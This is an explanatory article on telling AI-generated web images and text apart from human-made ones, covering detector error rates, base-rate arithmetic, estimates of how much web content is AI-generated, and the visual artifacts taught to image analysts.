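# How to tell whether images and blog posts on the web are AI-generated, and how reliable the cues are

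## Cues, error rates and base rates

Generative AI models are programs that produce text or pictures on request, and they have produced a good deal of what people see on the web since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Someone who looks up how to repair a garden wall may find a blog post with a photograph of a wall at the top, and wonder whether the writer knows about walls, whether a person wrote the post at all, and whether the wall exists. The reader usually has only the page to go on, and may notice a stock phrase, a brick that merges with its neighbour, or an author who has left no other trace online. Each of these is a cue, meaning any feature of an item or its surroundings that a person takes as evidence that the item is or is not AI-generated.

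Mistaking AI-generated content for real can do harm, and so can falsely accusing someone of using AI. After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, somebody posted an AI-generated image of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had looked at the bridge, and 32 services ran late (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a detector (software that estimates whether an item is AI-generated) flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, cite the case as a warning against treating a detector's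 score as a verdict; it was unresolved when they wrote.

### Why generators leave traces

The model that makes an item is its generator. For pictures this is usually a text-to-image model, which turns a user's written description (the prompt) into a picture. Most current ones are diffusion models, which produce an image by repeated denoising, as *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) explains. During training, the model processes enormous numbers of captioned pictures with random speckle added and learns to estimate what speckle to remove. To make a new picture, it starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time, guided by the prompt, until an image remains. No step counts fingers or works out where the light comes from. The model has learned which patches of colour tend to go together, so its mistakes tend to occur where each patch looks plausible but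 the whole picture is inconsistent. Such a visible flaw or oddity is called an artifact.

Training on pictures chosen for their attractiveness probably also pushes a generator towards a certain look, though this is an inference. Researchers at Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of their generator, Stable Diffusion, on LAION-Aesthetics, whose compilers had selected the images with a model that predicts how attractive an image is. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits that model. Stability AI says much less about what went into its newer generators.

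AI-generated articles come from large language models, which write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from probabilities learned from a vast amount of human writing. Some kinds of writing are more common in that material than in ordinary life. For example, journalists and academics use many em dashes, and Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* gives this as a reason models overuse them.

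Machine text is also more alike in content. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, ran a detector over websites first archived between 2022 and 2025. The pages it labelled AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, and they scored about twice as high for positive sentiment (0.70 against 0.34). The researchers found no statistically significant flattening of writing style as the AI share grew, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed believed in it. Readers' ideas about machine prose are therefore not always accurate.

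### Where the evidence lies

Much of the evidence is in the item itself, such as the wording and layout of an article or the hands, shadows and lettering in a picture. Occasionally this evidence is close to conclusive. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a website where, after ChatGPT's release, the car-maintenance guides all opened with a stray formatting marker of the kind that chatbots put in front of web code. Most cues are far weaker than that.

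Other evidence comes from the account, the site or the named author. He and Govindan also found 18 websites that collected their advertising money through a single account. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait and a bland biography. Each also stuck to a narrow subject, such as eggs, and had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts on it. A reader could learn more from the number of posts on such a site than from studying one of them closely.

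The remaining evidence is provenance, which covers who made the item, with what, and where it first appeared. A watermark (a hidden signal a generator adds to its output so that software can recognise it later) or an older copy of the same photograph can sometimes show whether the item is AI-generated without any judgement of style.

### A matter of degree

All this assumes that an item either is AI-generated or isn't. That is reasonable for a picture generated entirely from a text prompt, but some cameras pass photographs through AI-based enhancement firmware, and *TrueFake* (2025), a dataset for testing detectors, counts the results as real images. European Commission guidelines of July 2026 treat a photograph as authentic after cropping, colour adjustment or rescaling, but not after an object is inserted or removed or a face is altered. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues,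 2026) adapts these guidelines for its study of social media.

For text, there is no agreed definition of "AI-generated". He and Govindan want to leave out websites where a person wrote the text and a model then polished it. Visokay and colleagues count any page that a model generated or revised. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a study by a marketing firm, broadly counts an article as AI when the AI portion outweighs the human portion. So calling a polished human draft "AI" is correct under the second definition but not the first.

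Detectors also give conflicting results on mixed work. Visokay and colleagues tested two on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written with current language models, with a median of 77% of the words coming from the model. The open version of Pangram, a classifier trained on labelled examples, flagged 94.2% of them. Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, flagged 34.1%. Similarly, the image detector in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) did better on wholly generated images than on photographs with an AI-edited part.

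### Hit rates, false positives and the mix

Once the line is fixed, two rates describe how well any judge, whether a person or software, performs. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated items that the judge correctly calls AI (papers also say recall, sensitivity or true positive rate). The false positive rate is the share of human-made items that the judge wrongly calls AI; some papers instead give specificity, which is 100% minus this rate. Accuracy is the share of all items that the judge gets right, and it depends on the mix of AI-generated and human-made items in the test. The base rate is the share of all the items a person meets that are AI-generated. It depends on where the person is reading, not on their skill.

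Suppose a hasty reader has a hit rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%, a practised reader has rates of 93% and 4%, and each looks at 1,000 items.

| Reader and mix | AI items called AI | Human items called AI | "AI" calls that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty, half the items AI | 400 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 73% |
| Hasty, a tenth AI | 80 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 23% |
| Practised, a tenth AI | 93 of 100 | 36 of 900 | 72% |

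The hasty reader is equally good at telling AI items from human ones in both settings. When only a tenth of the items are AI, there are many more human items to misjudge, so false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Accuracy barely reflects this, falling only from 75% to 71%, and someone who called every item human without looking would score 90%.

When AI items are scarce, reducing false positives helps more than catching more AI items. At a base rate of one in ten, if the hasty reader learned to catch every AI item but still accused 30% of the human ones, the share of correct accusations would rise from 23% to 27%. If the reader still caught only 80% of AI items but cut the false positive rate to 4%, the share would rise to 69%. False positives are a problem for detection software too. He and Govindan point out that if 5% of websites were machine-written, a detector that missed none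 of them and had a 1% false positive rate would still be wrong about one in six of the sites it flagged.

A reader can also raise the hit rate just by being more suspicious, at the price of more false positives. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology concerned with judgements of this kind, therefore separates how well a judge tells two sorts of thing apart from how readily the judge says "AI". The measure of the former is called sensitivity (confusingly, since that is also a name for the hit rate) and written d′:

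$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false positive rate})$$

Here Z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. Z(0.80) is 0.84 and Z(0.30) is −0.52, so the hasty reader's d′ is about 1.37. The practised reader's is about 3.23. Someone who guesses has equal rates, so their d′ is zero whatever those rates are.

Now imagine a cautious reader who has the same d′ of 1.37 but says "AI" only half the time when it is true. That reader's false positive rate works out at about 9%, and at a base rate of one tenth about 39% of the accusations are correct, against the hasty reader's 23%. The two are equally good at telling the items apart. (The formula assumes that impressions of "AI-ness" follow bell curves of equal width for both sorts of item, which real judgements match only roughly.)

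### What a single cue is worth

The same reasoning works for a single cue, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. If a tenth of posts are AI-generated, the odds that a given post is AI-generated are 1 to 9. Suppose a phrase appears in 40% of AI posts and 10% of human posts. It is four times as common in AI posts, so seeing it multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 posts, 40 of the 100 AI posts and 90 of the 900 human posts contain the phrase, so 40 of the 130 posts with the phrase, or 31%, are AI-generated.

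If 10% of posts are AI-generated, and a phrase appears in 40% of AI posts and 10% of human ones, a post containing the phrase has about a 31% probability of being AI-generated. It is still more likely to be human, even though the phrase is four times as common in AI posts. If half of all posts were AI-generated, the probability would be 80%. The absence of the phrase is weaker evidence. The phrase is missing from 60% of AI posts and 90% of human ones, so at the 10% base rate, a post without it has about a 7% probability of being AI-generated.

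A cue's strength depends on the ratio between how often it appears in AI text and how often it appears in human text, so counts from AI text alone are not enough. Pew Research Center found that em dashes on English-language pages rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in January 2023 to 11.2 in January 2026. This is consistent with a growing amount of AI text, but it doesn't provide the ratio needed to judge a single page, and Pew cautions that people use em dashes too.

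The ratios for several cues can be multiplied together only if the cues are independent, which means that among human posts, those with one cue are no more likely than the others to have the next, and likewise among AI posts. If the cues are independent, a second cue with the same four-to-one ratio raises the odds from 4 to 9 (31%) to 16 to 9 (64%), and a third raises them to 64 to 9 (88%). Cues of style are seldom independent. A human columnist who likes em dashes may well like lists of three, since both are part of a polished magazine style. If two cues always appeared together, the second would add nothing and the odds would stay at 4 to 9. In an intermediate case, the second cue might appear in 60% of the AI posts that have the first and 40% of the human ones. It would then multiply the odds by 1.5, raising the probability from 31% to 40% rather than to 64%.

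Visokay and colleagues tested whether AI-text detectors make independent errors. They ran open Pangram and Binoculars on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, when practically every flag had to be a false positive. Both detectors flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected by chance, so their errors on human text were independent. Pangram's commercial detector, however, tended to miss the same AI texts as the open version. On a standard set of test texts, it missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version missed and only 4% of those that the open version caught. The researchers left it out of their main calculation because including it would have counted the same evidence twice. Anyone who runs a suspicious article through two detectors from one company has the same problem.

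### How much web text is AI-generated

The base rate matters a great deal, but it is uncertain. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. The measured shares, which all come from running detectors over pages in a public web archive, are well below that and vary considerably.

| Study | What it counted | When | AI share |
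|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | all English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages in any language with enough text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | newly published English-language websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | new English articles and listicles | early 2026 | 50% |
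| He and Govindan | whole English-language sites, mostly machine-written | January to July 2026 | at least 20.9% |

The estimates differ mostly because each team counted different kinds of pages. Pew Research Center sampled English pages of all kinds, including old ones. Search Engine Journal attributes most of the gap between Pew's 10% and Graphite's 50% to this difference, since people tend to use AI for articles rather than for forums or category pages. Pew's 35% figure for recent pages is limited by the fact that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date.

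Detector errors matter more in some of these studies than in others. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors on 55,400 articles. The detectors' false positive rates were between 1.4% and 1.8% on 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and they missed under 2% on average of 6,000 articles that Graphite had three recent models write. With half of the articles AI-generated and errors that small, correcting for them would hardly change the result. However, Graphite tested the detectors only on unedited model output, not on drafts that a person had reworked, which are the most likely to go undetected.

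The true share of AI-generated pages equals the flagged share minus the false positive rate, all divided by the hit rate minus the false positive rate. Pew's 10% is a raw flagged share. Its detector, open Pangram, also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, a rough false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues measured the same detector's hit rate on wholly AI-generated English text at 72.5%, though with a different cut-off. With these rates, Pew's 10% becomes about 13%.

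That is still far below the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues estimate for English-only pages one month later, using mainly the same detector. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which make up roughly two in five pages in the archive. Pew's cut-off also seems to have been stricter, since open Pangram flagged 4.5% of old English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' study, and a stricter cut-off misses more AI text. It is unclear how much each difference contributes, so for now the share for English pages as a whole is best taken as between a tenth and a third.

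Visokay and colleagues treat error more carefully than the other studies do. They scored 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and used those from before 2022 to measure false positives. They had set the cut-off to give a 1% false positive rate on test texts, but the rate on real bilingual pages was 28.5%, so a raw count would have included many pages written before ChatGPT existed. Commercial Pangram, run on 20,100 of the old pages, flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged. This is good evidence that the open version's flags there were mistakes. For other languages, the estimate of 17.0% is shakier because it relies on a hit rate of only 36%, measured on text from 2023-era models.

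Detectors can also miss text from newer generators, which lowers the estimates. He and Govindan judge each site from 15 of its pages together, and so wrongly flag only 0.12% of human-written sites. But their method, built on Binoculars, missed all 67 sites that they made with the commercial site builder Wix after its overhaul in September 2026, and every site that they generated with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. In their data, the share of machine-written sites dips among those first archived in the second half of 2025. They suspect that the detector was missing text from newer models, so they call their figure a lower bound.

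The share of AI-generated content varies so much across the web that no single figure is useful. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 it was 29.5% on .com pages and about 6% on .edu and .gov pages. It was 27.5% on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most central ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports partial or full AI generation in about 9% of 186,000 newspaper articles from summer 2025. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 2.5% of Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 and roughly 40% of articles on Medium and Quora. If the four-to-one phrase from the example above appeared in a post from that Reddit sample, the post would have a 9% chance of being AI-generated. For a new article from Graphite's sample, the chance would be 80%.

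### How many pictures are AI-generated

No comparable figure exists for images. Dolezal and colleagues say web-wide studies of other media are urgently needed, and the available figures each cover a single platform. Almost half of the images on the picture agency Adobe Stock were AI-generated in May 2025, according to a photo producer's count reported in PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). On Reddit, crowdsourced data put the share below 0.5% of image posts through late 2023. *Synthetic Politics* (2025) found that AI images were ten times as prevalent as AI texts in discussion of the 2024 US election on X.

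Social media feeds mix still images with video, which makes the estimates less precise. A June 2025 audit by the organisation AI Forensics found AI content in roughly 25% of top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. Rijsbosch and colleagues judged 177 of 500 posts (35%) from August 2026 to be generated or manipulated. That figure is not a base rate for any user's feed, because a fifth of the posts came from searches for words such as "deepfake" and "madewithai", and the count includes game footage and heavy conventional editing.

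Software detection is also error-prone. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini as an image detector on 340 images, half of which an earlier study had labeled AI-generated. The model's classifications matched the existing labels for 78.3% of the images, while 16.5% were false negatives and 5.2% were false positives. It therefore detected about 67% of the 170 images labeled AI-generated and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other 170.

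On a platform where 10% of the pictures were AI-generated, such a detector would flag about 16% of all pictures, and 42% of its flags would be right. The correction formula could recover the true 10% if the error rates held for the new pictures, but they often don't. Kamali and colleagues note that detectors lose accuracy when an image has been compressed, cropped or resized, and social media platforms routinely do all three.

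## The visual signs taught to image analysts

Detectors are unreliable on pictures from social media, so people still need to look for mistakes themselves. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) wrote a guide to doing this, *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs*. They generated 138 images with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Adobe Firefly, and added 9 AI-generated images from social media and 42 real photographs, some of which look fake. They sorted the visible signs into five categories: anatomical implausibilities, stylistic artifacts, functional implausibilities, violations of physics, and sociocultural implausibilities. In a 2024 experiment that Kamali and colleagues reported in 2026, an expert taught US intelligence analysts from this guide for half an hour, and the analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points.

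Some pictures offer far more to check than others. A single face against a blurred background leaves few places for a mistake. In one of the guide's examples, a generator was forced to fill in the background behind such a portrait, and it drew irregular ceiling tiles and lights. Full-length figures add hands and clothing, and crowds add small faces, which diffusion models often draw badly. Low resolution hides evidence from people too. Of two images made for the guide, one shows Joe Biden and the other blends his face with Donald Trump's. At an eighth of the original resolution, the two look much more like the same man.

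Small details come out poorly partly because most current generators denoise a compressed version of the picture, which a second network, called an autoencoder, then expands. *Krea 2 Technical Report*, by Lee, Millon and colleagues, describes how the company Krea built its 2026 generator. Krea tried a family of autoencoders that shrink a picture up to 32 times in each direction, and found that the compression put a hard limit on fine detail. At 32 times, a background face 32 pixels wide occupies a single cell of the compressed picture. Krea chose autoencoders that reconstruct pictures more faithfully, which is one reason small details are improving.

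Generators have changed a good deal since 2024, so a newer guide is a useful check on the older one. Natalia Stanusch wrote the second version of AI Forensics' *The Human Guide to Detecting AI Imagery* in March 2026. Stanusch orders the steps by difficulty and uncertainty, so the first checks are outside the picture, in the platform's AI label, the hashtags, the account's biography and any visible watermark. A missing label means little, because at least half of the AI content on platforms such as TikTok has none, by AI Forensics' count, and in October 2025 Instagram's web version did not display the labels at all. An account's oldest posts can be more revealing than its newest, because the owner may have made them with a cruder generator. Stanusch turns to artifacts only after these checks, and recommends finding more than one sign before concluding that an image is probably AI-generated.

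### Anatomy

Kamali and colleagues check any visible hands first, for missing, extra or merged fingers, absent fingernails and odd proportions. In faces, they look for pupils that are not round or do not line up, teeth that overlap the lips, and an empty gaze. Generators also mix up different people's limbs. In one of the guide's group pictures, a couple's fingers fuse together.

The last stage of training a generator can make these faults worse. In this stage, the generator produces pictures, other models score them, and training pushes the generator towards whatever scores well. Lee and colleagues found that rewarding only attractiveness and a good match to the prompt could teach the generator to make images that look plausible at first glance but have extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted lettering. This can happen because the general-purpose models that score such images often miss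 these faults. They therefore trained a separate model to detect structural errors and penalised the generator for them.

Fixes like this help explain why the extra finger, probably the most famous sign, has lost most of its value. An AI expert quoted in CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) said that distorted fingers and unnatural eyes have largely disappeared. In the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Amy Dawel, who led a study of AI-generated faces at the university, says that teaching people to look for a sixth finger or odd earrings has had limited success. She says this is because the generators have become too good and a fraudster would avoid a picture with an obvious flaw anyway.

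Stanusch partly disagrees, writing that wrong numbers of fingers and limbs still occur in images from newer models. The AI Forensics examples include two hands around a drinking glass, with fingers that merge and multiply. Both views can be right, because the faults have probably become rare in simple portraits but persisted where hands overlap objects or other hands, and people still post images from older and cheaper generators.

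Invented figures can illustrate how the sign loses value as the fault becomes rarer. Suppose that a few years ago half of all AI images with visible hands had a malformed one, against 1% of real photographs, where blur or an odd angle can make a normal hand look malformed. If a tenth of images were AI-generated, a malformed hand would have raised the probability of AI to 85%, and normal hands would have lowered it to 5%. If only 5% of AI images now have the fault and the other figures are unchanged, a malformed hand raises the probability to 36%, and normal hands lower it only to 9.6%, so they are almost no evidence that a picture is real.

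Real photographs show the same oddities. In a 2008 picture of Biden eating ice cream, his eyes look black and hollow because the resolution is low. Fashion photographers light eyes to make them glossy, and phone apps let anyone reshape a face. Some people have a missing finger or pupils that do not line up.

For public figures, a viewer can compare the ears, nose and mouth with known photographs. The earlobes in a viral AI image of Pope Francis differ from his real ones. Generators tend to produce better likenesses of people who have been photographed often. In the researchers' tests, Midjourney drew Queen Elizabeth II, who has 292,144 pictures on Getty Images, noticeably better than Rihanna, who has 96,241. Stanusch says that generators also tend to make public figures look younger than they are. These comparisons are more useful than a general sense that a face looks odd, if the reference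 photograph was taken from a similar angle and at around the same time.

### Style

AI-generated people often have waxy or glossy skin, and the scene around them can resemble a film still. Their hair may look too soft, or windblown when nothing else in the scene is moving. Stanusch describes a smooth glow, oversaturated colours, strong but flat light, and skin or fur that looks more like clay. Zooming in can reveal blur and leftover pixelated noise where two textures meet.

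Part of this look comes from selecting training pictures for their attractiveness. *The Rise of Opinionated Models* (2025) quotes Krea's engineers, who found that the LAION-Aesthetics scoring model strongly favours pictures of women, blurred backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images. A generator trained only on high-scoring pictures therefore learns from soft, bright ones. Krea sells a generator that is meant to avoid this look, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation, but other researchers can check the specific bias it reports.

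The blogger who quotes Krea also ran a test. A chatbot described an old photograph of the blogger, and two generators each made a picture from that description. OpenAI's generator produced shiny, smooth skin and a heavily blurred background, while Krea's avoided that look. The blogger tried only a few pictures and judged them by eye, but both generators worked from the same description, so the difference came from the generators and not from the request.

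Users can also change how polished an image looks. Kamali and colleagues used different combinations of customised Stable Diffusion models to generate a boy eating pizza in a park as a 3D render, a model photoshoot and an ordinary iPhone photo. Stanusch calls it an overstatement to say that AI imagery has one style, since people also use AI to imitate early film or home video. A grainy finish is therefore hardly any evidence against AI generation, though a glossy one is some evidence for it.

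A glossy look is weak evidence that an image is AI-generated. Cosmetics advertisements show flawless skin, many photographers grade their colours to look like cinema, and social media filters smooth skin much as generators do. The guide's examples of real photographs include magazine portraits, night photography and an athlete's official portrait with wind-swept hair. Gloss is stronger evidence in a supposed snapshot than in an advertisement, because few people retouch snapshots so heavily.

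### Objects and lettering

Functional implausibilities are things that could not work or be used. The 2024 examples include a staircase with more steps on one side of a man than on the other, a watch that emerges from an arm, and a guitar whose number of strings changes along the neck. In one AI Forensics example, a chair stands although part of a leg is missing, and its backrest is at right angles to the sitter's back. The generator has learned how chairs and sitters usually look, but it isn't required to produce a chair that could support a person.

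A generator can also apply a word in the prompt to too much of the image, which Kamali and colleagues call prompt overfitting. When they asked for a group of children in striped shirts, the generator put stripes on the wallpaper as well. This is hard to spot without knowing the prompt, but an unexplained colour or pattern that recurs across clothes, walls and props is a hint.

Image generators have quickly become better at lettering. The researchers compared three generated images of a student in a Northwestern University sweatshirt. A 2023 version of Stable Diffusion distorted the letters, its successor left out the "H", and Midjourney's sixth version spelled the name correctly in a font that would be unusual on a sweatshirt. Developers now deliberately train generators to render text. Lee and colleagues ran text-reading software over each training image, gave the extracted text to the model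 that writes the captions, and later rewarded the generator for rendering words accurately.

A correctly spelled headline or shop sign is therefore no sign of authenticity in 2026, but the small print is still worth checking. Stanusch found an Adidas logo with an "o" in place of the first "a", a shirt badge whose stars had different numbers of points, and a telephone dial with most of its numbers illegible. Compression can smear small letters in a real photograph, and counterfeiters misspell brand names, so one bad logo is moderate evidence that an image is AI-generated, and several unreadable signs in an otherwise sharp picture are much stronger evidence.

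Real objects can also be badly designed. Kamali and colleagues' real examples of confusing design include a marble staircase made by the Florentine architect Bernardo Buontalenti in 1574 and a dress by the designer Iris van Herpen. Odd clothing is weak evidence that an image is AI-generated because designers break rules on purpose. An unusable tool or piece of furniture is more suspicious because it is meant to be used.

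### Physics and inconsistent scenes

The parts of a photograph are consistent with one another because the camera captured light from the whole scene at once. An image generator can make each part convincing without making the parts match. One of the guide's pictures shows a man in short sleeves whose reflection has long sleeves. In another, three girls' shadows fall beneath and slightly behind them, while a tree's shadow falls to its left. A runner looks pasted onto the background because the two differ in lighting and sharpness.

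Scale and symmetry can also go wrong. Stanusch points to two pigeons that appear the same size although one is farther away, and to a top whose straps join the fabric differently on each side. Analysts can also compare earrings, pockets, and the two sides of a doorway. A mismatch is stronger evidence when the objects are designed to match, since few people always wear identical earrings or keep a room perfectly symmetrical.

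Shadows in a real photograph can fan out across the picture, although both guides tell readers to expect shadows from the sun to run in the same direction. Upright objects on flat ground cast parallel shadows, but parallel lines that run away from the camera appear to converge in a photograph, as railway tracks do. On uneven ground, shadows also bend.

A sounder check is to draw a line from a point on each object, such as the top of a post, through the matching point on its shadow. With a single light source, all these lines meet at one point when extended, or run parallel if the sun is exactly side-on to the camera. The parallel edges of buildings also converge, and each set has its own vanishing point, so a photograph of a street corner should have two, although Stanusch treats more than one as a warning sign. Wide-angle and fisheye lenses, which many security cameras use, make straight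 walls look curved.

These errors may well outlast the bad hands. Lee and colleagues report rewarding four things in the final stage of training: general attractiveness, following the prompt, accurate text and sound structure, which they describe as a check for faults such as extra fingers and malformed limbs. They mention no reward for consistent shadows or reflections. The inference is tentative because Krea is only one developer, and others may train for this consistency. Stanusch still lists shadows and perspective in 2026 but doesn't say how often the newest generators get them wrong. A clear mismatch, such as the long-sleeved reflection, is strong evidence of generation or editing, while a shadow that merely feels wrong is weak evidence.

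### Social and cultural fit

An image with no visible flaws can still show an unlikely scene. Kamali and colleagues include images of Barack Obama and Joe Biden in bright pink suits, people in bathing suits at a funeral, and baseball spectators in full team uniforms. In Eliot Higgins's fake pictures of Trump being arrested, the police officers all have the same face. That is a more useful sign than how unlikely the arrest seemed, since photographers later took real pictures of Trump at a Manhattan court.

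The generator combines things that the prompt mentions regardless of whether they belong together. Its training data also contain fewer pictures from outside the West, so uniforms, gestures and clothing from elsewhere are more often wrong. One example is Ukrainian soldiers with the wrong hats and a flag on the back instead of the arm.

Most viewers lack the knowledge needed to spot this, and that also leads them to suspect real images. One of the guide's opening test pictures is a real photograph of a Ukrainian serviceman with blue tape around one arm. The tape may look suspicious, but Ukrainian forces wore it to tell themselves apart from Russian troops. Generalisations about whole nations are even less reliable. The guide treats a hug between Japanese colleagues and a smiling Russian as warning signs, but some Japanese colleagues hug, some Russians smile for the camera, and real people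 have posed with bears.

Developers are working on the gaps in generators' knowledge. Lee and colleagues ranked the articles of English Wikipedia by importance, searched their captions for the roughly five million subjects that a picture could show, and gave priority to images of the rare ones. Generated uniforms should improve as a result. Better generators will still produce implausible events, because the person who writes the prompt chooses the scene. An unlikely scene is more a reason to search for other coverage than evidence in itself. A famous person's arrest, for example, would certainly have other coverage.

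### The stock-photograph look

Many blog illustrations contain none of these errors and still look generated. The subject is in the centre of the frame, in a generic office or kitchen. The light is soft, the background is out of focus, and the people are all attractive and look mildly pleased. Krea (2026) describes the default taste of most image models as "polished, safe, and nice".

The look begins with prompts that leave out most of the details. Lee and colleagues explain that training captions describe images in dense detail, while users tend to type something short and vague. A request for "a team meeting" doesn't specify the room, the ages of the people or the position of the camera, so the software has to fill in those details. Krea uses a language model, called a prompt expander, to turn a short request into a detailed one. The team found that such expanders can converge on a single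 safe style that scores well. They added a reward for variety to prevent this, and when they reduced it too far, the pictures quickly became alike again.

Image generators are biased towards the most common statistical properties of their training data, according to *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller et al.'s work on AI-generated faces. An average face is also a good-looking one, since people tend to find symmetry and typical proportions attractive. Dawel, quoted in ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, says the best AI faces are given away "by what's too right".

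In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues trained 45 people to attend to general qualities of a face instead of its flaws, and average accuracy nearly doubled. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* reports that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. Dawel and colleagues suggest that such qualities may remain useful signs for longer than artifacts will. But their test faces came from StyleGAN, an older kind of generator that draws faces without a prompt, and they don't yet know whether the training carries over to other generators.

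Generated pictures also become blander when developers try to please everybody. Developers often adjust a generator using people's choices between pairs of images. Weights & Biases' *Krea releases the open weights for FLUX.1 Krea* reports that public collections of such choices tend to introduce symmetry, soft texture and bland composition. Krea's engineers blame the mixing of tastes. If one person likes high-fashion photography and another likes minimalist drawing, a model trained on both people's choices satisfies neither. The engineers got better results from a smaller collection of under a million images that reflected one definite taste.

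One experiment produced an extreme form of this tendency by running without a user. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau connected a version of Stable Diffusion to a model that describes pictures. Stable Diffusion generated an image from a prompt, the second model captioned it, and the caption became the next prompt, for 100 rounds. They ran this loop 700 times with varied starting prompts and seven settings for randomness. The runs ended in only 12 recurring motifs, among them stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and urban night scenes, which the researchers called "visual elevator music". They got similar endings with other image generators, according to Digital Camera World's *Researchers let an AI generate thousands of images without human input*.

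Each caption probably leaves out whatever was unusual, and each new picture replaces it with something common. The experiment exaggerates what happens to an ordinary illustration, because a blogger goes through this loop only once and looks at the result. But it does show which way a generator drifts when nobody corrects it. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) notes that the system quickly lost the content of its starting prompt, no matter how varied the prompts were.

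Genuine stock photographs look like this for commercial reasons. A photographer who sells one picture to hundreds of buyers leaves out details that tie it to a particular place, brand or year. A centred figure and a plain background also leave room for a headline, and pleasant models avoid offending customers. Generators have probably learned some of the look from stock pictures, because their descriptive captions make them convenient training material. AI-generated images now make up a large share of Adobe Stock, so a blogger can buy one from an agency without knowing it.

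How strongly the stock look suggests AI therefore depends on what a human would have used instead. Suppose that 80% of AI illustrations have the look and that a tenth of all pictures are AI-generated. On a company blog, where the alternative is usually a bought photograph, perhaps 60% of the human-made pictures have it too, so seeing it raises the probability of AI only from 10% to 13%. On a neighbour's account, where perhaps 5% of real photographs look like stock, it raises the probability to 64%. These figures are invented, but there would be a gap between the two settings with any reasonable figures.

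The stock look, with a centred person before a blurred background, also leaves the fewest details to check, so the most common type of AI blog illustration is one of the hardest to judge by inspection. Some generators are now designed to avoid the look. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* promotes a generator, developed with Krea, as overcoming the "oversaturated 'AI look'". Lee and colleagues used no AI-generated images in the first stage of training, and they used attractiveness scores only to discard the very worst pictures. But they report that many other systems have converged on a narrow set of default styles, so in 2026 the look remains common among people who type a short prompt and accept the result.

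### One picture, step by step

Kamali and colleagues end their guide with an image of Bill Gates sitting on the ground in front of a garage shutter, looking sombre. They examine the whole scene first, then the small details. They don't weight the signs, so the multipliers in the table are rough judgements of how much each sign would change the odds that the image is AI-generated.

| What they checked | What they saw | Innocent explanation | Effect on the odds |
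|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | A famous man alone and dejected on the ground | Photographers do catch rare moments | ×3 |
| The hand | Nothing wrong | Good generators draw good hands | ×1 |
| The legs | No left foot; the legs merge | A tucked-in foot, dark clothing | ×5 |
| Face and hair | Glossy and radiant in gloomy surroundings | Flash or retouching | ×2 |
| The ear | Differs from a real photograph of Gates | A different angle or lens | ×5 |
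| The pupils | Misaligned | Low resolution | ×3 |
| Writing on the chest | Unusual design | An obscure brand | ×1.2 |
| The shutter | Distorted | Damage | ×1.2 |

If a tenth of such pictures were AI-generated, the starting odds would be 1 to 9. All the signs together multiply those odds by about 650, which gives a probability of nearly 99%. That is too high because the signs are not independent. A poor-quality, heavily retouched real photograph could have a glossy face, misaligned pupils, odd-looking writing, a smeared shutter and a lost foot. Counting only the strongest sign in that group leaves the scene, the legs and the ear, which together multiply the odds by 75, for a probability of 89%.

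Most of that weight comes from the legs and the ear, which require zooming in and a reference photograph. The first impression, of a rare scene and a suspiciously radiant face, multiplies the odds that the image is AI-generated by six, which brings the probability to 40%. A 2026 generator would probably draw both feet, line up the pupils and straighten the shutter, and it might well get the ear right. A viewer would then have little evidence beyond the first impression.

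## What a half-hour of training did for 32 analysts

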